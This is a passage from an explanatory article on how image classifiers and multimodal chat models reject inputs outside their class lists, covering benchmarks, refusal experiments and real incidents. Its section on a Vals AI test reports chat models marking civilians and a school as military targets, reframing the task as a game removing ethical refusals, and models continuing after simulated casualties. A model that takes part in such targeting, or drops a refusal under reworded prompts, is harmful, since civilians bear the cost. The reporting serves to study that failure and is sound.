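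ViM had the best average result, apart from a method that mostly reacted to differences between scanners and stains. It measures how far a picture's features stray from the usual variation in the training pictures, and combines this with the ordinary class scores. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 scores on plankton and also found ViM clearly the best, although it reported each score with whichever network suited that score best. ViM ranks lower on ImageNet, so its success in two specialised fields suggests that combining different kinds of evidence may transfer better to new domains than relying on one.

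### Accepting only if every signal looks normal

De la Jara and colleagues' remedy, the Complementary Evidence Guard, also combines evidence. It works on top of an existing score such as MCM:

1. The user collects about 1,000 pictures of listed classes. They don't need labels.
2. For each new picture, the program computes the original score, the level and the sharpness.
3. It converts each number to a percentile among the 1,000 pictures.
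4. It takes the lowest of the three percentiles and accepts the picture if that exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a picture of a fox is at the 30th percentile for MCM, the 35th for sharpness and the 1st for level. The guard rejects it because it uses the lowest of the three, whereas their average, 22, would look unremarkable. Requiring three normal results also rejects more listed pictures, so the threshold must be lower than for one signal. To keep 95% of listed pictures, it must be between the 1.7th and the 5th percentile, depending on how often the three signals are low together.

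The next table shows FPR95 with CLIP before and after adding the guard. The average covers five datasets and weights ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST equally.

| Original score | Average, before | Average, after | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.6% | 30.5% | 60.0% | 53.9% |
| MaxLogit | 40.2% | 30.1% | 72.7% | 54.3% |
| Energy | 68.0% | 32.1% | 97.0% | 56.9% |
| GL-MCM | 38.1% | 28.8% | 53.1% | 52.7% |
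| Mahalanobis | 40.0% | 21.7% | 96.6% | 57.3% |
| NegLabel | 56.4% | 29.2% | 46.2% | 46.0% |

The choice of score matters much less with the guard, which is useful for someone who can't test every score. The extra information seems to be responsible, because MCM's average rose to 54.1% when the researchers replaced level and sharpness with random numbers.

The guard mostly improves scores that were unsuited to a dataset, adding little to those that already worked well. It also helps little with unlisted pictures that closely resemble listed classes. With ImageNet's list and MCM, it cut FPR95 from 31.9% to 16.0% on wild plants, but only from 79.9% to 72.0% on the near pictures in NINCO. The guard has no basis for rejecting an unlisted picture whose level, sharpness and original score are all normal.

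The researchers designed the guard using smaller samples of the same five datasets, so the table probably overstates its benefit. The test on other models is stronger evidence because they fixed all the settings beforehand. MCM's average improved with both SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, but 5 of the 15 results across the three models got worse. On ImageNet with SigLIP 2, FPR95 rose from about 52% to 58%. A milder version, which gives the original score two thirds of the weight, made large losses rarer but reduced MCM's FPR95 by only about 1 to 2 points on average across the wider set of datasets. The researchers also chose that weight after seeing where the full guard had failed.

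Somebody also has to make sure that all 1,000 pictures in the batch show listed classes, although the pictures need no labels. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that treated a class as unlisted but left that class's pictures in the data used to fit the detector, and the scores came out reversed. The same mistake at a farm gate could be milder but harder to notice. If 5% of the batch were foxes, and they had the lowest levels in it, a typical new fox would land around the 2.5th percentile for level instead of near zero, and the guard might let it through.

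## Experiments that let chat models answer "unknown"

The rejection scores in the last two sections all need a threshold, and many also need a dictionary or a batch of local pictures. Multimodal chat models allow a simpler method, in which the user lists the classes in the prompt and adds a sentence such as "If the picture shows none of these, answer 'unknown'."

CLIP always picks a name from the list, but a chat model generates its reply piece by piece and isn't limited to the listed names. Given the fox and a list of dog, cat and rabbit, it might write "dog", "unknown" or "fox". "Fox" is the most informative, but a program that expects a listed name may treat it as an error.

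A plain text reply comes with no score, so the user can't set a threshold. If the model refuses too often, the user has to reword the instruction and test it again, without knowing how much the refusal rate will change. FPR95 and AUROC both need a score, so most of these experiments count refusals instead.

### Everyday photographs

Wang and Nalisnick tested six chat models from 2024 and early 2025 with the ten classes of CIFAR-10: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They used 3,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 1,800 belonged to one of these classes and 1,200 did not. They prompted the models to answer "unknown" if a photograph belonged to none of the classes.

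The experiments used three versions of the prompt. One asked the model to reason step by step before answering, one allowed only the answer, and one asked the model to describe the picture first. The last column of the table is calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

| Model | Unlisted accepted, reasoning first | Unlisted accepted, answer only | Unlisted accepted, description first | Listed rejected, reasoning first |
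|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 28.2% | 50.8% | 10.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 24.3% | 78.5% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21.8% | 45.1% | 27.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.3% | 16.3% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

The best models made few mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 pictures were unlisted, Qwen 2.5 72B would accept one or two of the unlisted ones and reject about 15 of the 900 listed ones.

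The performance of the smaller and older models depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Qwen 2 accepted 8% of the unlisted pictures when it had to describe them first, but 79% when it could give only the answer. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that such models have to describe a picture before they can judge whether any class fits it. A user who wants quick, cheap replies will probably ask for just the answer, which was the worst choice for four of the six models.

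The test was fairly easy, though, because the ten classes are broad and mostly unlike each other. On a similarly short list of classes, a similarity-based score (MCM) had an FPR95 of 5.0% using only CLIP. Wang and Nalisnick also think the chat models were very likely trained on such pictures, so the photographs may not have been unfamiliar. Like FPR95, the table doesn't show whether the accepted pictures got the right label.

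The paper gives no results for this test without the instruction, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from that one sentence. For damaged pictures, it does make the comparison. Wang and Nalisnick took 1,000 photographs of listed classes and added noise, blur, pixelation or abstract patterns at several strengths. Without permission to refuse, the models became less accurate as the damage increased. With it, they refused more of the badly damaged pictures, and the answers they still gave were nearly all correct. (The paper plots these results without listing exact rates.)

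In one example, the researchers gave the models a very noisy picture of a cat. Three models answered "dog", "person" and "automobile", although "person" wasn't one of the listed classes. Two of the larger models replied that none of the classes applied, even though the prompt hadn't offered that option. When the researchers added an instruction allowing "unknown", all the models gave that answer.

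The damaged pictures all belonged to a listed class, so this test doesn't show whether the models would refuse a clear picture of a fox.

### Heart traces and galaxies

In a more specialised test, the models had to label pictures of heart traces (electrocardiograms, or ECGs) as normal or abnormal. Wang and Nalisnick used 500 traces of each kind and added 500 pictures of random lines. They prompted the models to answer "unknown" if a picture didn't look like a heart trace or if they could assign neither label.

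The instruction clearly changed some answers. Without it, Qwen 2.5 3B described a random scribble as having a regular rhythm, with all the expected waves present, and labelled it "normal". With it, the same model wrote that the lines didn't resemble a heart trace and answered "unknown". These are the results with the instruction, again worked out from the published precision and recall:

| Model | Random lines accepted | Real heart traces rejected |
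|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 69% | 7% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 89% |

GPT-4o mini rejected every picture of random lines, but it also rejected about 89% of the real traces, so it did only slightly better than a program that always answers "unknown".

Some of those rejections may have been right. A general-purpose model that can't tell a normal trace from an abnormal one should reject most of them, and it was prompted to do so. The paper counts all these rejections as mistakes and doesn't report how often the accepted traces were labeled correctly. Qwen 2 might have been guessing between "normal" and "abnormal" on every real trace, despite its almost perfect results in the table. A hospital would need to check this before choosing it over GPT-4o mini.

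Random lines are also easy to tell from a heart trace. A brain-wave recording would have been a harder test and a more realistic example of someone uploading the wrong file.

The galaxy test went worse. Wang and Nalisnick gave the models 5,000 galaxy pictures to sort into four shapes, such as "smooth and round" or "seen edge-on". Volunteers had already classified each picture, and the researchers used the volunteers' disagreement to measure how ambiguous it was. The models' accuracy fell sharply as disagreement rose, and letting them answer "unknown" helped only slightly.

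Part of that fall was unavoidable. When fewer than half of the volunteers agreed on a shape, the "right" answer was only the most popular one, and even an expert would often disagree with it. But a model that could recognise ambiguous galaxies would have refused more of them and kept its accuracy up on the rest, and that didn't happen. Wang and Nalisnick attribute the failure to a lack of specialist knowledge.

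They also found a way to predict it without labelled pictures. The model describes the same picture 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and a program turns each description into an embedding. The caption diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of descriptions, so it is higher when the descriptions differ more. For damaged everyday photographs, the score rose with the amount of damage, and the pictures that a model refused had higher scores than the ones it answered. For galaxies, the score stayed about the same however much the volunteers disagreed.

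A user moving to a new field could therefore collect some clear pictures and some doubtful ones and check whether the score differs between them. If it doesn't, telling the model to answer "unknown" probably won't help much. The user could also reject pictures using an adjustable threshold on the score, though generating 20 descriptions per picture would be slow and expensive.

### Answers that aren't on the list

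Chat models also don't always follow the opposite instruction. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put all 1,000 ImageNet class names in the prompt and told chat models to choose only from those. The models still gave answers that weren't on the list.

The researchers had relabelled 31,250 ImageNet pictures by hand, so they could separate those that showed a listed class from those that didn't. The table gives the share of answers outside the list. Its first column of percentages is a weighted average of the researchers' figures for pictures with one correct label and pictures with several.

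| Model | Pictures with a listed class | Pictures with no listed class |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.0% | 42.5% |

All four models gave answers outside the list more often when the correct class wasn't on it. This suggests a crude rule of rejecting any picture for which the model's answer isn't on the list. With GPT-4o, the rule would accept about 95% of the pictures that had a listed class, but also about 84% of those that didn't. That is poor, although it isn't a fair test of what GPT-4o could do, because the prompt had forbidden answers outside the list.

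Kisel and colleagues treated these answers as a problem and replaced each one with the listed name whose text embedding was closest. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 53% to 63% on the corrected labels. Replacement makes sense when the model has used a different name for a listed class. It does harm when the picture belongs to no listed class, because it could change a correct answer of "fox" to "dog". With Qwen3-VL, the replacement was correct for only about 39% of the answers outside the list.

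That harm doesn't show up in the researchers' accuracy figures, because they counted any answer as correct for the 1,345 pictures (about 4.3%) that had no valid class. Their test therefore can't measure refusal, since a model would get the same credit for writing "unknown" as for writing "dog". Leaving those pictures out would lower GPT-4o's best result only slightly, from 82.4% to about 81.6%.

They also ran a multiple-choice test with one right answer and three wrong ones. Accuracy was 10–15% lower when the wrong options were ones that another classifier tended to confuse with the right one, instead of random ones. GPT-4o's drop was slightly smaller. Scored against ImageNet's original labels, it fell from 99.6% to 90.7%. With all 1,000 names as options, it got 74.7%. OpenAI had seen a much larger drop when it gave CLIP captions that were close to the truth, so chat models seem to share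 this weakness to some degree. A developer who tests a chat model with a few unrelated classes will overestimate how well it handles a list of similar ones.

### Questions the picture can't answer

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) tested 18 chat models on *MMOOC*, a benchmark of over 41,000 pairs of pictures and questions. Some questions can't be answered from the picture, such as one that asks what a dog is holding when there is no dog. Others include something false or irrelevant but still have a clear answer, and a model that refuses those is also wrong. These aren't classification tasks, but as in classification, the user wants an answer when the picture supports one and a refusal when it doesn't.

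The models mostly answered yes/no questions that had no answer. Averaged over the five types of unanswerable question, Gemma 4 31B refused 48% of the questions, Qwen3-VL 8B refused 23% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 19%. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 refused 22%, slightly less than the 27-billion-parameter version.

The format of the question made a big difference. On questions with a false premise, Gemma 4 26B scored 86.5 out of 100 when it could answer freely but only 28.5 when it had to choose from options, and no model scored above 37 on the multiple-choice version. (The score is the average of the refusal rate and a mark for the explanation.) This could be a problem for classification, because a class list is also a set of options, and offering options may push a model towards picking one. But the evidence is mixed, because the questions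 weren't the same in the two formats, and most models did better with options on questions about unclear spatial relations.

An instruction to refuse made Qwen3-VL 8B better on the unanswerable questions but worse on the answerable ones, similar to what happened with the heart traces. Asking the model to reason step by step gave a better balance between the two. Additional training on examples also improved refusals in the three models that Zhu and colleagues tried, but it lowered their scores on MMStar, a general test of picture understanding, by about 4 to 5 points.

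Two problems make the ranking of the models unreliable. The first is that OpenAI's o1, which had the best overall results on the unanswerable questions among the commercial models, helped write and filter the questions. The researchers kept a question only if o1 and two other tested models agreed on whether it was answerable, which probably removed many of the questions o1 would have got wrong.

The other problem is that some of the newest models did implausibly badly. On answerable open questions with a misleading premise, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 21.75, below the much older and smaller LLaVA 1.5 7B at 28. Claude Opus 4.6 can understand simple pictures, so an inability to do so doesn't explain its score. Cut-off or badly formatted replies could explain it, though Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this. Until somebody repeats the test, the low scores for Claude and Gemini are weak evidence about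 how well these models refuse.

In one small check, the researchers sent some of the questions without a picture, so the only sensible response was to refuse. Gemma 4 26B refused 92% of the time, o1 78%, and GPT-4o only 26%. The difficulty of the pictures can't easily explain these failures to refuse.

It is unclear how well late 2026 models refuse to classify pictures that fit none of the listed classes. Wang and Nalisnick's results suggest that larger and newer models handle everyday pictures of this kind well if the prompt lets them refuse, and there is no obvious reason for that to have got worse. But *MMOOC* gives little support for assuming that a more capable model is better at refusing, and its newest Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, is older than Claude Opus 5.5, which people were using by November.

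### Commercial models asked to find military targets

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a test of newer commercial chat models on drone and satellite pictures. Developers didn't build these models to choose military targets. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called frontier systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover military decision support.

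In one exercise, Vals AI asked models to mark targets in drone footage, using mostly synthetic scenes of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. In another, the models marked and ranked targets in real satellite pictures of Minab, Iran, where an elementary school stands next to a military complex. Many models marked the school. An American strike had hit that school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

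Marking a school as a target resembles an open-set error, but Vals AI mainly wanted to know whether the models would agree to do such work. It didn't specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, so its findings can't be used as an error rate for a real weapons system.

A model's reluctance to do a task is also hard to separate from its ability to recognise what is in the picture. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of 32 trials with a plain request. Three OpenAI models never marked it when asked plainly, but did so in 28% to 41% of trials when the prompt presented the task as a game. They may therefore have left the school unmarked at first because they avoided the task, not because they recognised a school. Tests of rejection should record these as separate outcomes, since a change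 of wording can remove an ethical refusal while the picture stays the same.

In the third exercise, the models surveyed a battlefield and only had to report whether people were visible. Simulated strikes followed the positive reports, and most models continued after seeing the casualties. A model could classify every picture correctly and still contribute to killing civilians, because "people visible" is the right answer for both civilians and soldiers. Permission to answer "unknown" wouldn't help, since the correct answer is clear. The designer would have to change the classes or what happens after a positive report.

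## Field studies and accident reports

In a clinic or on a road, somebody has to deal with the result after a program accepts or rejects an input. Refusals and false alarms cause much of their trouble at this stage, which benchmarks leave out. None of the systems below is a multi-use classifier. Their developers fixed the classes in advance, and all but the wildlife classifier had a single narrow purpose. They are relevant because a user who adds rejection to a multi-use classifier will face the same problems with refused inputs and ignored warnings.

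Researchers who spend months at a site can count the classifier's refusals there, but the count may not apply elsewhere. Accident investigators can reconstruct one failure in great detail, but because they start from a failure, their work can't show how rare such failures are. News stories and lawsuits are weaker evidence of both causes and rates. Reporters hear about a false alarm that brings armed police, but rarely about the many that staff dismiss.

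### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if untreated. Google built a system that looks for it in photographs of the back of the eye and rejects photographs too poor to grade. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how nurses used it at 11 clinics in Thailand. They visited regularly over eight months to watch the screening and interview the nurses, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

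Before the system arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist, whose review could take up to ten weeks. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they could judge the photographs. An automatic answer within minutes was therefore very useful when the system gave one.

In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs, mainly because of lighting. Retinal photographs come out best in a dark room, where the pupil opens wide, but only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. This was covariate shift, since the lighting changed the photographs but not the classes.

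The share of patients affected was probably higher than 21%. Suppose the nurse takes one photograph of each eye, and a single refusal leaves the patient without a result. If refusals were independent, about 38% of patients (1 − 0.79²) would have at least one. But both photographs came from the same room and camera, so the refusals can't have been fully independent, and the true share would fall between 21% and 38%.

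When the system refused a photograph, the patient was referred to a specialist, usually at another site on another day. Many patients would lose a day's work and pay for the journey, and some would worry about a disease they didn't have. NZ Optics lists time, cost and travel among the hardships that concerned the nurses. Because of these hardships, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Nurses also spent time retaking photographs or trying to edit them so that the system would accept them, and they were annoyed when it refused a slightly blurred picture that they could read well.

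Slow internet connections also caused delays and sometimes forced clinics to reschedule appointments, because they had to upload each photograph before the system could grade it. These delays would not be counted in a rejection score, but a patient who has waited since early morning and goes home without an answer is affected in much the same way as one whose photograph the system rejected.

We can't tell from the study whether the system was too strict, because we don't know how many of the refused photographs it would have graded correctly, or how many diseased eyes it would have passed as healthy. The nurses' complaint shows that people could read some of the refused pictures, but the system may not have been able to. The study does show that the harm done by a refusal, the *c* in Chow's rule, depended on things outside the software, such as the distance to the nearest hospital. A threshold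 that suits a clinic with an ophthalmologist on site could therefore be a bad one for a remote village.

The team reduced that burden without changing the threshold. Under a revised procedure, eye specialists reviewed the refused photographs alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel.

Accuracy figures for this kind of screening can leave out refusals. An earlier comparison with human graders found specialist-level accuracy on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, but all of them were gradable, so the test could not measure how the classifier would handle unreadable ones.

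A later trial in Thai clinics came closer to ordinary use, with 7,651 patients in the analysis. The system found 91.4% of the patients with sight-threatening retinopathy, while retina specialists found 84.8%, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the others. This is good evidence that the system works on the patients it grades. 31.5% of patients got a referral, but this total combines disease, ungradable photographs and poor eyesight, so we can't tell from it whether the refusal problem had gone away.

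### Location and broader groups in SpeciesNet

A classifier that refuses to give a specific answer can still give a broader one. SpeciesNet, a program for wildlife-camera pictures that Google released in 2025, can do this. It has a fixed set of more than 2,000 labels, most of them species and some broader groups such as the cat family. One model finds the animals in a picture, another classifies them, and a set of rules combines the results.

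One of these rules uses the camera's location. The user can enter the country, and in the United States also the state, and the program checks whether the classifier's top species lives there. If the classifier answers "European badger" for a camera in Ohio, the program moves up the taxonomy and instead reports a group that does occur in Ohio, in this case the weasel family, which includes the American badger. The effect is similar to cutting the class list for each site, as Jeon and colleagues did for BioCLIP 2, but the user only has to enter a place.

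Another rule deals with doubt between species. When no species scores high enough, the program adds up the scores within each genus, then each family and so on, until a total passes a threshold of 0.65. The scores here are invented:

| Picture | Species scores | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | red fox 0.90 | red fox |
| B | red fox 0.40, swift fox 0.30 | fox genus (0.70) |
| C | red fox 0.40, coyote 0.35 | dog family (0.75) |

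A plain threshold of 0.65 on the top score would have rejected B and C. Someone counting foxes can still use B, and even C rules out deer and raccoons, so refusing this way loses less information than returning a blank.

SpeciesNet's developers report that it names a species for about 83% of animal pictures, and that about 95% of those names are right. In selective classification terms, its coverage is about 83% and its selective risk is about 5%. Both figures are averages over a large collection of test pictures. Results differed so much between sites in the camera-trap experiments described earlier that a biologist who sets up a new camera should expect results noticeably better or worse than these averages.

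Neither rule really detects unlisted species. Adding up scores helps when the classifier splits its score among related species on the list. If the animal isn't on the list and the classifier gives "coyote" 0.9, the score isn't split, so the rule leaves the error in place. The location rule will catch that error only if coyotes don't live in the area. It can also block a correct answer, for example when an animal has escaped from a zoo or a species has just spread into a new region, which may be the sighting a biologist most wants to hear about.

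### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, had access to the car's recorded data and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

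The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It had four classes for moving objects and obstacles: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", which meant an unknown object. So it did have a way to decline to name something. This is how it classified her, and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
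|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
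| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

None of the predictions before the last two rows put her in the car's path, although she was walking towards it the whole time.

The system predicted an object's path from a goal it assigned by class and from the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. Whenever the object's class changed, the system stopped using the history and treated the object as new.

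A system needs at least two positions to tell which way something is moving, and a few more to be confident. Each time this system changed its classification of the woman, it set aside her earlier positions, which were the only evidence that she was crossing the road. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the goal the system assigned her with that label was wrong, because vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane and she was crossing it.

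Classifying an object as "other" was no safer. The system assigned unknown objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Being unable to identify an object is no reason to assume it will stay put, and here the assumption was harmful. Rejecting an input is cautious only if the system then acts cautiously.

Even the right label might not have been enough, because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that one would cross only from measured movement, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. If the label had switched back and forth between "pedestrian" and "other", the system would have lost the person's movement history in the same way.

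A correct prediction as late as 2.6 seconds before the impact could have avoided the crash. Going by the speeds and distances that the NTSB published, the car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly braking could build up. Under those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, which would have left about 6 metres to spare if the brakes responded at once. The system first placed her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, and it planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, that was no longer possible.

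When the system recognised an emergency, it was designed to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could have made the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. By then it could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

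Braking hard would have mattered even 1.2 seconds before impact. Police calculated that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, well above the system's own limit. At that rate, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, roughly the distance it had left. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. Instead, it travelled nearly all of that distance during the second in which the system suppressed braking.

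The classifier was only part of the cause. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, among other factors. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving, without fully replacing them, so there was no independent backup.

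After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own estimate for one known accident, and it doesn't show how the new version would handle other unusual cases.

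The investigation is very strong evidence about how this crash happened, because it rests on the car's recorded data. It doesn't show how often the system misclassified people, because nobody investigated the pedestrians it had handled correctly. The lesson about tracking also applies to multi-use classifiers used on video. CLIP's margins between class names are so narrow that a small difference between frames could easily change the label, and a program that restarts tracking whenever that happens would have the same fault as Uber's.

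Driverless cars are now an everyday service in several American cities. Waymo, one of the main operators, publishes comparisons in which its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These comparisons provide crash rates, which accident reports cannot, but they come from the company itself and do not measure classification errors. Even so, Waymo recalled its software in May 2025 after some of its cars hit unusual obstacles, including chains, gates and similar barriers.

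### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

A gun detector has one listed class, and almost everything its camera records is an unlisted input. Omnilert, a security company based in Virginia, sells software that searches images from a school's existing cameras for visible firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how alerts that reach a set threshold go first to the company's monitoring staff and then to the school's security personnel, who decide whether to involve the police. In principle, a threshold followed by two rounds of human review is a sound arrangement.

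On October 20, 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Maryland with a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sends an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17 p.m.: the school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
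- 7:23 p.m.: the first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The district's reviewers had rejected the alert within two minutes. Police arrived 17 minutes after that, because the principal hadn't seen the cancellation.

The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused the video to enlarge the picture. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

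The district sends alerts and cancellations to principals only to keep them informed. But anyone who gets a message that appears to show a student with a gun may act on it, and some of the people who got this one had no part in checking it. The inspector general recommended a review of how many people receive alerts, regular training for school executives and police, and the use of Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the school system loses control over the notifications once the police are involved.

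Accounts differ on why the software raised the alert. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted not to the bag but to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that extended slightly beyond his fingers. The two explanations overlap, since the bag was presumably the thing in his hand. One way to settle the question would be to edit the bag out of the image and run the detector again. The result would be stronger evidence than a plausible explanation given afterwards, even one from an official investigator.

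The inspector general also found no evidence of racial bias. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. According to The Baltimore Banner, part of the reasoning behind the finding was that the software looks only at a moving object and doesn't consider a person's race or gender. That isn't enough to rule out bias, because a detector can make more mistakes with one group than another even if race isn't an input. For example, darker skin might make it harder to separate a hand from a dark object in poor light. Testing for bias would require comparing false alarms across groups, adjusted for how often each group appears on camera.

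Four of the students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. They allege that at least six police cars pulled up and that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). According to the complaint, the officers ordered the boys onto their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. No court has tested these claims. Allen gave a similar account to The Baltimore Banner soon after the incident. Stills from body-camera footage, published with *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection* (Griffith, 2026), show officers confronting a group of students.

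The complaint also alleges that the software reported 90% confidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report and adds the allegation that Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image, missed the mistake and forwarded it. If the figure is right, the alert would have passed a threshold of 0.8, as did the fox labelled "dog". The students want damages and a court order that, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, would bar the county and its schools from using this or any comparable detector until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

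One case can't show how often the detector is wrong, but the inspector general found that the district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. Some of the others may have been correct, since an alert may need no call if, for instance, the camera has picked up a police officer's own gun. Still, the low rate suggests that a score of 90% doesn't mean a 90% chance of a dangerous weapon.

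The detector could do this badly per alert and still be very accurate per picture. If the 9,500 cameras the investigators counted had raised 5,000 alerts in two years (an invented figure consistent with "thousands"), each camera would have raised about one every four years. A camera takes an enormous number of pictures in that time, nearly all without a gun, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts, but it could also make the detector miss a real gun, and these reports don't show how many guns it misses.

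Reports of other incidents are similarly incomplete. The AI Incident Database's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) records another alert at a Baltimore County school, where police found no threat. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where an AI detector identified six real firearms. This counts seriously in favour of such systems, but to weigh it, a school board would also need to know how many false alerts the district had and how many guns the detector missed.

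### A weapons detector switched off in Pennsylvania

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested a different kind of detector for months, then stopped using it. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the system, which is called Wi-AI and uses no cameras. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry change the path of Wi-Fi signals, and the software looks for patterns it associates with a concealed weapon. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Hempfield was joining a group of 15 school districts expected to try the system.

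An AI weapons detector at a Pennsylvania high school had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). Many students carry these things every day, so a detector that confuses them with guns could raise frequent false alarms. They are also easy to foresee, unlike the strange inputs a classifier might receive in an unfamiliar place. Months of data collection at the school hadn't solved the problem.

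The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, at which point the system could have become its main form of security. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local television station, "It's not near 95%". But 95% would have been a poor target for a device that checks everyone. Suppose 2,000 unarmed students come in each morning and the detector is right about 95% of them. It would flag 100 students a day. At three minutes per search, staff would spend five hours searching students every morning, and after a few weeks of finding water bottles they would probably search less carefully.

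Skip Smith, CurvePoint's chief executive, said that Hempfield had been a test site and not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency." That could mean that the school's entrance, with its own walls, doors and crowds, differed from the places where the company developed the system. It could equally mean that this kind of sensor has trouble telling a binder from a gun anywhere. More data from the school might help with the first problem but not the second. The published accounts include no count of false alarms and no results by type of object, so there isn't enough information to distinguish between the two explanations.

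The district will get its money back, and Holtzman said it was open to testing the technology again. For now, the school is relying on the walk-through detector it already had.

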